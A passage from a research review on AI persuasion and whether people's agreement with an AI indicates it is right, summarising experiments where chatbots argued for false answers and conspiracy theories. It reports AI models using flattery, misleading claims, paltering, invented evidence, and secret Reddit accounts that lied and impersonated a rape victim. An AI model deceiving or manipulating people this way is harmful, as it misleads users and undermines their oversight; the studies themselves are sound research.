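In the first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after each conversation, and the advisor's record affected how often they switched to its answer. On the last question, 95% of those with a helpful advisor switched, compared with 80% for a mixed advisor and 61% for an unhelpful one. Even 61% is well above the baseline, although these students had just learned four times in a row that the advisor was wrong. They later rated its reliability at 2.5 on a scale from 1 to 7, and thought it was about as likely to have made honest mistakes as to have been told to mislead them.

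The advisor's record affected how much students trusted it, but did not help them judge its latest answer. When the helpful advisor argued for a false answer, it persuaded students 96% of the time. Across all three groups, students switched to false answers at least as readily as to true ones (a ratio of about 0.93, not significantly different from 1).

Students who had been right and students who had been wrong mostly changed places, and accuracy on the last question went from 51% to 47%. Their average confidence rose from 21% to 76%. If asked whether they were sure, these students would have said yes much more convincingly after the conversation than before it, although they were no more accurate.

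### Judging an advisor without feedback

The second experiment repeated the first with 128 students who never learned the correct answers. On the last question, the helpful advisor persuaded 90% of them, the mixed advisor 88% and the unhelpful advisor 89%. Without feedback, the unhelpful advisor was still about as persuasive as the others after four wrong answers in a row.

Jones and colleagues had expected otherwise, because people can sometimes judge an advisor without knowing the answers. Pescetelli and Yeung (2018), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, showed 46 people two boxes of dots for a fraction of a second and asked which box held more. Participants then heard advice from recorded voices. Some of these advisors were right 80% of the time and others 60%. Half the participants got no feedback after individual answers, yet the more accurate advisors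 still influenced them more.

Pescetelli and Yeung's explanation is that people use their own judgement in place of an answer key. Suppose a person is right with probability a, an advisor is right with probability b, and their errors are independent. On a question with two options, they agree with probability

ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

The task's difficulty was set so that participants would be right on about 71% of trials. They would then agree with the better advisors about 63% of the time and with the worse ones about 54% of the time. Participants can distinguish the two kinds of advisor more reliably by focusing most on trials where they feel sure, because their confident answers are usually correct and an advisor who contradicts one is probably wrong.

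If a is 0.5, the formula gives 0.5 whatever the advisor's accuracy. The students in Jones and colleagues' experiment were in this position, because exactly half of their answers to the first four questions were right. Their confidence in those answers averaged 93%, so they could not use it to tell which disagreements to count against the advisor. People who are usually right about a subject would learn more from whether the advisor agreed with them. But the method also fails when person and advisor make the same mistakes, as Pescetelli and Yeung point out, because each shared mistake looks like confirmation.

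The students noticed some of the false claims. When the advisor disagreed with them in the first four conversations, the helpful one persuaded them 83% of the time and the unhelpful one 53%. Jones and colleagues think the gap reflects the truth of the claims rather than growing trust, partly because it was already there in the first conversation, when the advisor had no record. Students also said afterwards that the helpful advisor had been wrong less often. Yet they did not become more sceptical of the unhelpful advisor itself, and on the last question they followed it just as readily as the helpful one.

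### A bare answer instead of a conversation

The third experiment helps to separate the effect of argument from deference. Half of its 420 students had conversations as before, while the other half saw one line stating which answer was correct, with no reasons. The researchers also varied whether students got feedback and whether the advisor had a helpful or unhelpful record. This time, the last question was the one each student had answered correctly with most confidence, 95% on average, and the advisor always argued for the wrong answer. The chance baseline was below 3%. The table gives the share of students who abandoned their correct answer:

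| | Helpful record | Unhelpful record |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Bare answer, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Bare answer, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

Overall, conversations persuaded 42% of students and bare answers persuaded 17%. A bare answer contains no argument, so most people who accepted it were presumably deferring. The extra 25 percentage points could have come from the arguments in the conversation, but also from the model's fluency, friendliness or persistence. The answer was false every time, so none of the extra agreement was insight. The instructions called the bare answer a hint from "an experimental AI assistant", which may have put some people off, so the comparison isn't perfectly clean.

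Some of the advisors' answers to the first four questions were true, and conversation made those answers more persuasive by a much larger margin than it did the false ones. Among students without feedback whose answer the advisor contradicted, a bare answer persuaded 25% when it was true and 32% when it was false. A conversation persuaded 81% when the answer was true and 48% when it was false, which raised the ratio of true to false persuasion from about 0.8 to about 1.7. So agreement after argument can be evidence that an answer is correct even where deference to a bare answer is not, at least among people who already hold a firm view. The evidence is uneven, though, because the gap in the first conversation was only 65% to 59% in this experiment, compared with 88% to 54% in the second experiment.

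The table also shows that, in conversations, students gave up their correct answer about equally often with feedback (an average of 44% across the two records) and without it (43%). Feedback made them more willing to believe the advisor that had been right and less willing to believe the one that had been wrong. The added trust was misplaced here because the advisor with the perfect record was about to give its first wrong answer.

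The same habit would be useful if advisors kept performing as they had before. Suppose one advisor is still right, the other is still wrong, and people accept their answers at the rates in the table. Agreement would then have a ratio of 67/21, or about 3.2, with feedback and about 0.8 without it. But the information would come from the advisor's record, so an observer who already knows the record would learn nothing more from agreement based on it, as Barnett's argument about copying from a classmate implies.

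On the study's main measure, a record of helpful advice had a similar effect whether the advisor conversed or only stated an answer. People may therefore have learned that the advisor's answers tend to be right without forming a bond with it, much as they would learn to trust a thermometer.

### Human advisors

The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisors, using American adults recruited online, with an average age of 37. The human advisors were other participants, who received the same instructions to persuade as the model. The answer they had to defend was assigned at random, so 48% of the time it contradicted their own answer. Everyone receiving advice got feedback, and their advisors had either a helpful or a mixed record. On the last question, recipients were about 90% confident of their answer, and the advisor again disagreed with it and was right about half the time.

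Across all five conversations, people ended up with the AI's answer 83% of the time and with the human advisor's answer 65% of the time. On the last question, the AI persuaded 90% of people if its record was helpful and 55% if it was mixed. Human advisors persuaded 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may expect machines to behave more consistently than humans. They also suggest that human advisors may have undermined a good record by explaining correct answers badly. When defending a true answer, human advisors made false statements in 35% of conversations (one claimed that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall), while the AI did so in about 5%.

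The researchers conclude that trust in AI starts high and is lost rather than gained. The AI already won 83% of disagreements in the first conversation, and a helpful record did not raise that figure significantly. But their data leave some room for doubt, because the first-conversation figure included many more true claims than the last question did. In an exploratory comparison that tried to correct for this, a helpful record raised the AI's success rate from 74% to 90%.

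The human advisors were less persuasive than the AI, but agreement with them was more informative. They persuaded 65% of people when arguing for a true answer and 33% when arguing for a false one, while the AI persuaded 78% and 63%. If an advisor is equally likely to be right or wrong, someone switching to the advisor's answer raises the probability that it was right to about 66% for a human and 55% for the AI. The gap between the AI's success with true and false answers narrowly missed statistical significance. The difference between the human and AI gaps was not significant either, so the experiment does not establish that agreement with an AI is less informative than agreement with a human.

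### When the truth had an advantage

To find out when true claims have an advantage, Jones and colleagues pooled 677 conversations in which the AI disagreed with the participant and its track record was unrelated to whether it was now right. The AI persuaded participants 81% of the time when its answer was true and 71% when it was false. Nearly all of this difference came from people who had been confident in their own answer beforehand. The table compares the researchers' estimates for different levels of confidence with the raw results. Its ratios are for participants switching answers, because all of them had first disagreed with the AI.

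| People who first disagreed | Switched to a true answer | Switched to a false answer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, first conversation, all experiments | 82% | 60% | 1.37 |
| AI, last conversation, first experiment | 76% | 82% | 0.93 |
| AI, last conversation, fourth experiment | 78% | 63% | 1.24 |
| Human, last conversation, fourth experiment | 65% | 33% | 1.97 |
| AI, estimate for people 50% confident | 83% | 82% | 1.01 |
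| AI, estimate for people 90% confident | 77% | 60% | 1.28 |

Confidence mainly helped people resist the AI when their initial answer was right. People who started with a wrong answer yielded to it almost as often when they were confident as when they were unsure. This is probably because people who are confident and correct often know something that contradicts a false argument, while people who are unsure have little to test it against. But people tend to consult an AI about things they are unsure of. In these experiments, participants gave only 21% of their initial answers with at least 90% confidence, and 45% of those were wrong.

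Part of the truth advantage came from the AI conceding. Despite its instructions, it conceded in 8% of the conversations in which it had to defend a false answer, and in only one of the 1,467 in which it defended a true one. One question accounted for almost half of these concessions. In that question, a sourdough starter doubles in size every day and fills its jar on day 10, and participants had to say when the jar was half full. The answer is day 9, and the AI conceded 54% of the time when it had to argue for day 5.

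When the researchers removed conversations with concessions from the pooled data, the overall advantage fell just short of significance, although the effect of confidence remained. In the fourth experiment, GPT-5 never conceded in 702 conversations, while human advisors conceded in about 6% of theirs. Jones and colleagues had dropped the sourdough question by then, but they think the change of model also mattered. If newer models concede less often when they are wrong, questioning them will expose fewer of their errors.

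### What went with success, and who resisted

The researchers used another language model to label the tactics in all 3,563 conversations. When the AI argued for a true answer, it used more mathematics and appealed more often to general principles, but neither tactic predicted whether it persuaded people. Flattery and misleading statements did predict persuasion, although human raters often disagreed about which statements were misleading. The AI persuaded people less often when it appealed to authority or acknowledged the other person's point before correcting it, but these two associations disappeared after controlling for the other tactics.

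A model might flatter people because they are already starting to agree with it. To reduce this problem, the researchers analysed only the advisor's opening message and controlled for how the participant had begun the conversation. Flattery was then the only tactic that predicted success, with about 2.5 times the odds. This is still a correlation, because the researchers didn't assign flattery at random. If flattery does cause people to agree, it would do so whether the answer was true or false.

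Participants who said they had studied physics, logic or probability gave more accurate answers in those subjects but were no harder to persuade. *Need for cognition*, a liking for effortful thinking, was the clearest personal predictor of resistance. People one standard deviation higher on this trait were about 4 percentage points less likely to give in. Shaw and Nave also found that people who rarely opened their chatbot scored higher on this trait, but in their second experiment it did not reliably predict whether people followed the advice once they had asked for it. Jones and colleagues' analysis does not establish whether people with a higher need for cognition were also better at telling true claims from false ones.

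### How far the results reach

In the third experiment, 42% of students in the conversation groups abandoned correct answers they were almost sure of, so low confidence does not explain all the persuasion. The choice of questions is a more serious limit. People did no better than chance on them, so they had little knowledge to check the advisor against. Agreement should be more informative in subjects people know well. The finding that people cannot judge an advisor without feedback also comes entirely from undergraduates at one American university, because everyone in the adult sample who received advice got feedback.

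Participants earned nothing extra for correct answers. Payment might have made them more careful, but it probably would not have eliminated their reliance on wrong advice, since Marcoccia and colleagues found that payment only reduced it. The conversations were also short, and the researchers measured beliefs immediately afterwards, so some of the switches may not have lasted.

Both models are now old, and both were instructed to persuade. Newer models vary in how they respond to such instructions. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), several showed no consistent truth advantage, while GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote the conspiracies.

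GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 could generally answer these questions correctly when asked directly, so when they were assigned a false answer, they usually had to argue against the one they would otherwise have given. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that the truth advantage may partly be an advantage for whatever answer the model already favours. In ordinary use, an AI usually argues for the answer it produced, so its errors may be harder to catch.

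The results for human advisors offer some support for this. When advisors had to argue against their own initial answer, they persuaded 74% of people if the answer they defended was true and 26% if it was false. When they argued for their own initial answer, the figures were 56% and 43%, a gap small enough to be due to chance. False answers therefore seem to have been less persuasive largely because advisors had difficulty defending something they did not believe. If the same is true of AI, a person's switch to the model's answer would be even weaker evidence when the model is sincerely mistaken than it was in these experiments.

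## Persuasion towards true and false claims

Many experiments on AI persuasion have tested only whether a chatbot can move people towards the truth. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand in which conversations with GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20%, and the reduction lasted at least two months. The AI never argued for a conspiracy theory, so the experiment can't show how many people it would have persuaded of a false claim.

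A study in which the AI advisor argues only for correct answers can estimate how often people agree when the advisor is right, which is only the numerator of the likelihood ratio. A control group that has no conversation can show that the conversation changed minds, but a persuasive falsehood changes minds too. To estimate the denominator, how often people agree when the advisor is wrong, researchers need a second, randomly assigned group in which the same advisor argues for the opposite answer.

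### A quiz with paid persuaders

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, recruited 1,242 people online, 888 as quiz takers and 354 as persuaders. Of the quiz takers, 180 worked alone, 354 chatted with a human persuader and 354 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic. The quiz had ten questions, each a trivia, illusion or forecasting question with two possible answers. For each question, a random draw decided whether the persuader had to argue for the right answer or the wrong one.

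Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when quiz takers chose the answer the persuaders were defending. Quiz takers knew that their partner could be a person or an AI and might not give helpful input.

Liu and colleagues measured *compliance*, the share of questions on which the quiz taker chose the persuader's answer. This is final agreement, so it includes people who would have given that answer anyway. The group that worked alone shows how common they were. If a is the accuracy of people working alone, they would match a right recommendation with probability a and a wrong one with probability 1 − a. They got 70.2% of the questions right, so the ratio for someone who never spoke to a persuader is

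a / (1 − a) = 70.2 / 29.8 ≈ 2.36

The last two columns of the table assume that a persuader is equally likely to be right or wrong.

| | Agrees with a right answer | Agrees with a wrong answer | Likelihood ratio | Chance it is right after a yes | Chance it is right after a no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 70.2% | 29.8% | 2.36 | 70% | 30% |
| After chatting with Claude | 88.6% | 45.7% | 1.94 | 66% | 17% |
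| After chatting with a human | 85.1% | 35.4% | 2.41 | 71% | 19% |

People's agreement with Claude was less informative than the answers they gave on their own, while their agreement with human persuaders was about as informative as those answers. Claude was more persuasive than the humans by 3.5 percentage points when defending right answers and by 10.3 points when defending wrong ones, which is why its ratio is lower than theirs. Refusals to agree became much more informative with either persuader.

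The accuracy figures that Liu and colleagues report do not exactly match the compliance rates. Quiz takers were correct 82.4% of the time when Claude argued for the right answer and 55.1% of the time when it argued for the wrong one. With human persuaders, the figures were 78.0% and 62.4%. These figures are arguably fairer to compare with the 70.2% for people working alone, which also measures accuracy, and they give ratios of 1.84 for Claude and 2.07 for humans. Claude's persuasion therefore made agreement weaker evidence on either measure, while whether human persuasion did so depends on the measure.

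The accuracy figures also give a rough idea of how informative a switch was. Claude raised accuracy by 12.2 points when it was right and lowered it by 15.1 points when it was wrong. If nobody moved away from the answer Claude was defending, these are the shares of quiz takers who switched, and a switch has a ratio of about 0.81, which is weak evidence that Claude was wrong. For human persuaders the gain and the loss were both 7.8 points, so a switch to their answer told an observer nothing. (The compliance rates are kinder to both, with ratios of about 1.2 for Claude and 2.7 for humans.)

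This happened even though Claude persuaded a larger share of its doubters when it was right. On the same assumption, it won over about 41% of the people who would otherwise have got a question wrong, and only about 22% of those who would have got it right. But 70% of quiz takers would have disagreed with a wrong answer and only 30% with a right one, so Claude had many more doubters to convert when it was wrong. Liu and colleagues make a related point about their own design: because people working alone already did fairly well, truthful persuaders had less room to improve accuracy than deceptive ones had to reduce it.

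In a follow-up, Liu and colleagues used DeepSeek v3 and replaced the forecasting questions with questions about finance and conspiracies. People working alone got 75.3% right, which gives a ratio of 3.05. People were correct 83.6% of the time when DeepSeek argued for the right answer and 57.8% when it argued for the wrong one, so the ratio fell to 1.98. On the trivia and illusion questions that both studies used, DeepSeek was significantly more persuasive than the earlier human persuaders only when arguing for wrong answers.

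Both models lost influence as the quiz went on, while human persuaders did not. On the first question, compliance with Claude was about 13 points higher than with human persuaders, and this lead shrank by about a point with each further question. DeepSeek's lead started at about 7 points and shrank at a similar pace.

Most of the decline in compliance came from Claude's wrong answers, where it fell by about 1.6 points per question. The fall for right answers was about half a point per question and could have been chance. A straight line through these figures puts Claude's ratio at roughly 1.7 on the first question and 2.2 on the tenth, so agreement became better evidence that Claude was right.

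Quiz takers seem to have become less willing to follow the models after noticing their errors. Liu and colleagues looked for cases where someone stayed at least 80% confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one. Compliance with Claude was 72.6% before such a case and 60.5% after it, while the same experience with a human persuader made no difference. Quiz takers knew enough to recognise some of the errors, unlike the students who got no feedback in Jones and colleagues' study. They may also have tired of the models' style, since a language model that rated the chats identified far more repeated rhetorical patterns in the AI's messages than in the humans'.

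### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

The quiz gave persuaders more room to mislead than to inform. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, reduced this imbalance by choosing undecided people. (The paper is a retitled revision of the conspiracy study mentioned at the end of the previous section.) In four experiments, 3,996 American adults each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it. Only those whose rating was between 25 and 75 out of 100 could take part.

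Each participant then discussed the theory with a chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned the chatbot either to argue that the theory was true or to debunk it, and in three of the experiments they allowed it to invent evidence. An automated fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true, so the debunking chatbot was almost always arguing for the truth. The table shows the average change in belief on the 100-point scale.

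| Chatbot | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

Points of belief don't convert directly into agreement rates. But when the shifts in the two directions are about equal, as in the first two experiments, an observer who learns only that someone moved towards the AI's view learns almost nothing about whether that view was true. OpenAI's ordinary safeguards made no difference here. GPT-4o with the safeguards argued for the theory in 97% of the conversations where it was instructed to, the same share as the version without them.

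Very large changes of mind were more informative. In the first experiment, 16% of people in the debunking group moved at least 40 points towards the AI's view, compared with 7% of people who heard the theory defended, so a shift of that size was about 2.3 times as likely when the AI argued for the true view. Defending the theory persuaded many people that it might be partly true, while debunking it persuaded fewer people but led some of them to abandon it almost entirely. The fourth experiment showed the same pattern.

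Part of this difference may come from the scale. The average starting belief in the first experiment was 55, which left less room to rise than to fall. A 40-point increase from there would end at 95, and a 40-point decrease would end at 15. Someone who started at 65 couldn't rise by 40 points at all.

Participants' opinions of the conversation were a poor guide to whether the chatbot's claims were true. In the first experiment, they rated the arguments for the conspiracy theory as stronger than the arguments against it (4.11 against 3.84 out of 5) and said they learned more new information from them. Their trust in AI also rose more after the chatbot defended the theory. Costello and colleagues suggest that unexpected claims may seem more informative, and that people who half believe a theory may find a chatbot that supports it less adversarial. However, a pooled analysis of all four experiments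 reports higher ratings for the debunking chatbot, so a good rating isn't a sign of falsehood either.

### Correction and accuracy

After the chatbot defended a theory, Costello and colleagues told participants that it might have misled them, then had another AI rebut its false claims in a second conversation. Belief fell by 19.2 points in the first experiment and 15.4 in the second, ending slightly lower than at the start. In the fourth experiment, people who had heard a theory debunked also had the second conversation, and their belief in it stayed lower afterwards.

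So agreement that has survived a competent attempt at correction is better evidence than agreement measured straight after the original conversation. But this correction had advantages that someone who took wrong advice from an AI at home would normally lack. It came within minutes, it began with an admission of possible deception, and the second AI had the whole transcript and the first AI's instructions.

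In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues instead told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments, whichever side it was on. When it argued for conspiracy theories, the share of its claims that were plainly false fell from 22.8% in the second experiment to 5.9%, and its effect on belief fell by roughly two-thirds. Debunking worked about as well as before.

In 14.8% of the conversations where the chatbot was supposed to support the theory, it never made a real attempt to do so. It often began presenting accurate information and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief fell by an average of 14.4 points in those conversations. In the rest, it did argue for the theory but had only about 64% of the effect it had in the second experiment. Participants' agreement became more informative because the AI had become worse at defending falsehoods, and participants may not have become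 any better at judging its arguments.

The instruction did not remove the problem, because a chatbot can support a false conclusion with true statements. It can pick out suspicious facts, leave out the context and place true claims side by side so that they imply something false, which is called *paltering*. Even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, arguing for a conspiracy theory raised belief in it by 10.7 points in the first experiment, 11.5 in the second and 5.1 in the third. A user can therefore check every fact in an AI's answer, find nothing wrong and still agree with a false conclusion.

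Some models already behave as if they had this instruction. In the fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues gave four newer models permission to invent evidence. When told to promote a theory, Claude, Gemini and Grok mostly complied, but GPT-5.2 attempted to do so in only 21% of conversations and argued against the theory in 62.5%. As a result, belief fell by 14 points among the people GPT-5.2 was told to persuade. Agreement with GPT-5.2 on these topics is much better evidence that a claim is true than agreement with the other three, but an observer would have to know how the model behaves before giving that agreement extra weight.

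### What people would say in public

In the fourth experiment, participants also wrote an imaginary social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. Five language models rated whether each post supported the theory.

After a chatbot argued against the theory, the share of people willing to publish a post supporting it fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share willing to publish one opposing it rose by 22.2 points. When the chatbot argued for the theory, the share willing to publish a supporting post rose by only 8.8 points with Claude, 8.5 with Grok and 4 with Gemini, and all three increases could have been due to chance. Yet on average, these models had changed private belief as much when arguing for the theory as when arguing against it. The difference in willingness to publish was just as large among people whose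 private belief had not moved towards the AI's view.

For conspiracy theories, a public statement seems to be better evidence than a private rating. Costello and colleagues cite earlier findings that people don't want to share inaccurate content and that doing so can damage their reputation. But defending a conspiracy theory can damage a person's reputation even if the theory is true. Most of the wrong answers an AI might give, such as a mistaken tax deadline, carry no such stigma, so people would have less reason to hesitate before repeating them.

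### Why people come to agree with an AI

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) offers the best-supported explanation so far for why AI is more persuasive than people, which is that it can supply more information. In four experiments, 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations with AI models or human persuaders. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the policy issues and were paid for about eight hours of research. The AI moved people's attitudes 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Among people who had opposed the position at the start, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% for the different groups of human persuaders.

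The debaters wrote 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. To test whether length and speed mattered, the researchers made the AI write at human length and speed. Its lead over debaters who had received extra coaching then disappeared. The restriction also cut the number of checkable claims the AI made in a conversation from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness.

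The number of accurate claims was a weaker predictor (75%), which suggests that the number of claims people heard mattered, whether or not the claims were true. Participants were very poor at noticing inaccuracy, as the share of inaccurate information they heard had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether they felt their partner had lied or made things up. If people respond to the quantity of information in this way, hearing many claims should raise their agreement with both right and wrong answers, which would push the likelihood ratio towards 1.

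The policy questions had no correct answers, so the experiments did not measure that ratio. The researchers also didn't assign the number of claims directly, and shortening a message changes many other things too. The experiments leave open whether each claim adds to the persuasive effect, whether a longer list is more likely to contain the one argument that a particular person finds convincing, or whether people take a long list as a sign of a strong case. If the second explanation is right, some of the agreement could come from insight.

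Developers can make the problem worse by training models to persuade. In three earlier experiments with 76,977 people, Rand and Summerfield and their co-authors found that extra training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and changing their instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that took part in this research, reports that the same techniques made the models less accurate. Users would then agree more often with a model that was less likely to be right. A later section covers models that learn from human approval, which can have this result without anyone intending it.

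Liu and colleagues proposed a different explanation, that AI models express more conviction. Claude used words such as "absolutely" and "completely" more often than human persuaders did, and using these words was associated with higher compliance. The evidence for this explanation is weaker, because DeepSeek used such words even more often than Claude but was less persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that the newer models they tested used fewer of these words than humans did, and the models' advantage did not shrink when the researchers accounted for this.

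People also behave differently when they think they are talking to an AI. In the experiments in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed their partner was an AI and others believed it was a person, but a language model wrote all the replies and always argued against the participant's view. Those who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. In pilot studies, people had described AI as having fixed positions or no real opinions, so participants may have seen little point in trying to convince it.

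Withheld objections matter because objecting is one of the few ways a user can discover that an answer is wrong. Jones and colleagues' model sometimes conceded when defending a false answer, but a user who doesn't object won't prompt a concession. But Tomaino's topics had no right answers, so those experiments can't show whether the withheld objections would have cast doubt on more false claims than true ones.

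It is also unclear how much of AI's persuasiveness this explains. Hackenburg and colleagues did not tell participants whether their partner was a person or an AI, and the AI was still more persuasive. Its long, fast messages may have left people less time to think of objections, but beliefs formed this way usually fade sooner, and the AI's effect did not. After five to ten months, it had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, so the AI had kept at least as large a share. Most of the effect had disappeared in both cases, which is a reason not to treat a person's view at the end of a conversation as their settled opinion.

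### From the laboratory to the world

If AI is this persuasive, its influence should be visible outside experiments, but so far there is little sign of it. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) looked for it in the American midterm elections of November 2026. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans accounted for about 90% of that spending, yet polls in key races had underestimated the Democrats by about four points. One campaign used chatbots to text voters, and only 1.7% replied. OpenAI's first report on groups that had used its models for propaganda covered five covert influence operations, none of which gained a real audience.

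The election evidence is weaker than it looks because advertisements differ from conversations and polls miss for many reasons. The 1.7% reply rate is more useful because it suggests where persuasion fails. Experiment participants have agreed to read what the AI writes, often for ten minutes or more, and Tadepalli suspects that people who volunteer for such studies don't hold their views very strongly. Simon (2026) likewise argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that getting people's attention is difficult and changing a view they already hold is even harder.

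Linch guesses that AI is currently somewhere between an average person and an average professional persuader in persuasive ability, giving more weight to its modest effects in the world than to the experiments. But Linch also describes a case that suggests greater ability, in which researchers in Zurich secretly ran GPT-4o accounts on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their opinions. The accounts changed more minds than about 98% of human users. They lied freely, and one posed as a victim of rape. People on the forum had asked for counterarguments, so the accounts did not have to win their attention.

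*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) separates attention from persuasiveness more clearly. In this field experiment, Kalla gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. For some, the chatbot quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Others had an ordinary chatbot and then a single conversation in which the AI openly tried to persuade them. Eight weeks of quiet argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the one open conversation moved it by 21. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger AI persuasion poses to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into that kind of conversation.

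This addresses the concern that AI will change the minds of people who never asked for its opinion. It is much less reassuring about whether a colleague's agreement with an AI is evidence that the AI was right. The colleague asked for the recommendation, read the reasons and discussed them, so the AI already had the attention that political campaigns struggle to get. In this respect, the laboratory conversations are more like ordinary advice than like an election campaign.

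Ordinary advice still differs from the experiments in ways that could change the ratio. Outside the laboratory, people can look things up, ask a friend or wait a week, any of which might expose a wrong answer. An AI also tends to defend its own answer there, not one assigned by researchers. We can't tell from Kalla's results how much these differences matter, because the chatbot argued against whatever view each participant already held, and the policy question had no correct answer.

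## Evaluators who research an AI's answer

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments that were closer to ordinary advice, because the AI's mistakes were its own. They told participants that an AI was usually but not always right, then asked them to work out whether it was right on particular questions. The experiments belong to research on *scalable oversight*, the problem of supervising AI systems that may know more than their supervisors.

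People check AI answers less consistently in everyday use. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38% of participants said they always verify what an AI tells them and 51% said they do so selectively. Some checked only when an answer looked wrong, which lets plausible mistakes through. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that people checked wrong answers no more than right ones when the screen showed no sign of uncertainty. When it showed how uncertain the answer was as a whole, they reported searching the internet for 51% of wrong answers and 40% of right ones. Recchia and colleagues avoided selective checking by asking everyone to check every answer.

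### Questioning the model

In the first experiment, 192 people recruited online each answered four two-option questions. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, a constructed language. The researchers had already tested the AI, a 2023 OpenAI model called GPT-3.5, on the questions, and it had answered 75% correctly. Each participant received three questions the AI had answered correctly and one it had answered incorrectly.

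Participants gave a probability for each option before and after talking to the model. They could not use the internet, but the instructions taught them ways to catch mistakes, such as asking about one fact at a time or restarting the conversation to see whether the model gave the same answer. They typically spent about seven minutes on a question.

The evaluators' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, still significantly below the 75% they would have scored by copying the model. They moved further towards the model's answer when it was right than when it was wrong. After the average shift, someone who began at 50% would give the model's answer a probability of about 82% if it was right and 69% if it was wrong.

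Participants ended up with the correct answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's original answer was wrong. They therefore accepted about 62.5% of its wrong answers, and their overall accuracy implies that they accepted about 82% of its right ones. That gives agreement a likelihood ratio of about 1.3, so it raises the probability that the model was right from 75% to about 80%. Rejection, even after questioning the model, lowers that probability only to about 59%.

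Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations to see how participants had avoided the wrong answer. In 40 of them, participants had caught the model contradicting itself, worked out the right answer from what it told them, or both. In another 20, the model had supported the right answer, so participants had not needed to resist its mistake. The other 12 included slips, prior knowledge and conversations that produced nothing useful. The researchers warn that looking for contradictions would fail against a model that is consistently wrong or one that can deceive people competently.

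Half the participants had first read two arguments written by the model, one for each option. They moved less towards the model's original answer than the other participants did, and they were more accurate when that answer was wrong, without a comparable loss of accuracy when it was right. If this result holds, agreement is better evidence that an AI's answer is correct when people have already seen the argument for the other option.

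The evidence for that is mixed. Recchia and colleagues had not planned the comparison of accuracy on wrong answers. Their planned test, of whether the arguments widened the gap between movement towards right and wrong answers, found no significant effect. Overall accuracy was 73% with the arguments and 69% without them, a difference that could be due to chance. (Full debates, in which two AIs also answer each other, come in a later section.)

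### Looking the answer up

In the second experiment, people had more time and better sources. The researchers paid 106 freelancers in Britain to work through 48 questions on law, surgery and Lojban translation over several weeks. Participants first gave a probability for each option, then read a reasoned answer from GPT-4 and revised their probabilities. After that, they spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without AI, and gave final probabilities. GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions.

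Half the participants also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. On one item, participants had to choose the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." The guidance for that item included looking up the exact meaning of the verb in each option.

The guidance did not help. Participants who had it got 73% right, and those without it got 74%. Copying GPT-4's answers would have scored 75%. Ten more people researched the same questions without seeing any AI answer, and they also averaged 73%. Two of the ten scored higher than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers.

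Despite these similar scores, the groups' agreement with GPT-4 could differ greatly in its value as evidence. If the ten unaided researchers' mistakes were independent of GPT-4's, their agreement with it would have a ratio of 73/27, or about 2.7, and would raise the probability that it was right from 75% to 89%. The true ratio is probably lower because some questions are hard for everyone. People who have seen the AI's answer could reach 74% accuracy by accepting 95% of its right answers and 89% of its wrong ones, a ratio of only 1.07, or by accepting 85% and 59%, a ratio of 1.44.

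The changes in confidence suggest that participants accepted many of the wrong answers. Their confidence in GPT-4's answer rose after they read it and rose again after they researched it, even when it was wrong. Going by the averages that Recchia and colleagues report, someone who began at 50% without guidance would have ended at about 88% if the answer was right and 78% if it was wrong. With guidance, the figures would be about 85% and 78%.

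Research roughly doubled the odds that participants without guidance gave to the correct option. But part of this gain did not require them to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. When an AI is right three times in four, anything that makes people more confident in all its answers will, on average, raise the odds they give to the correct option.

Confidence in wrong answers still rose among the last 39 participants, even though they earned an extra $15 for almost every correct answer and had explicit permission to research for longer.

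### Why checking had this effect

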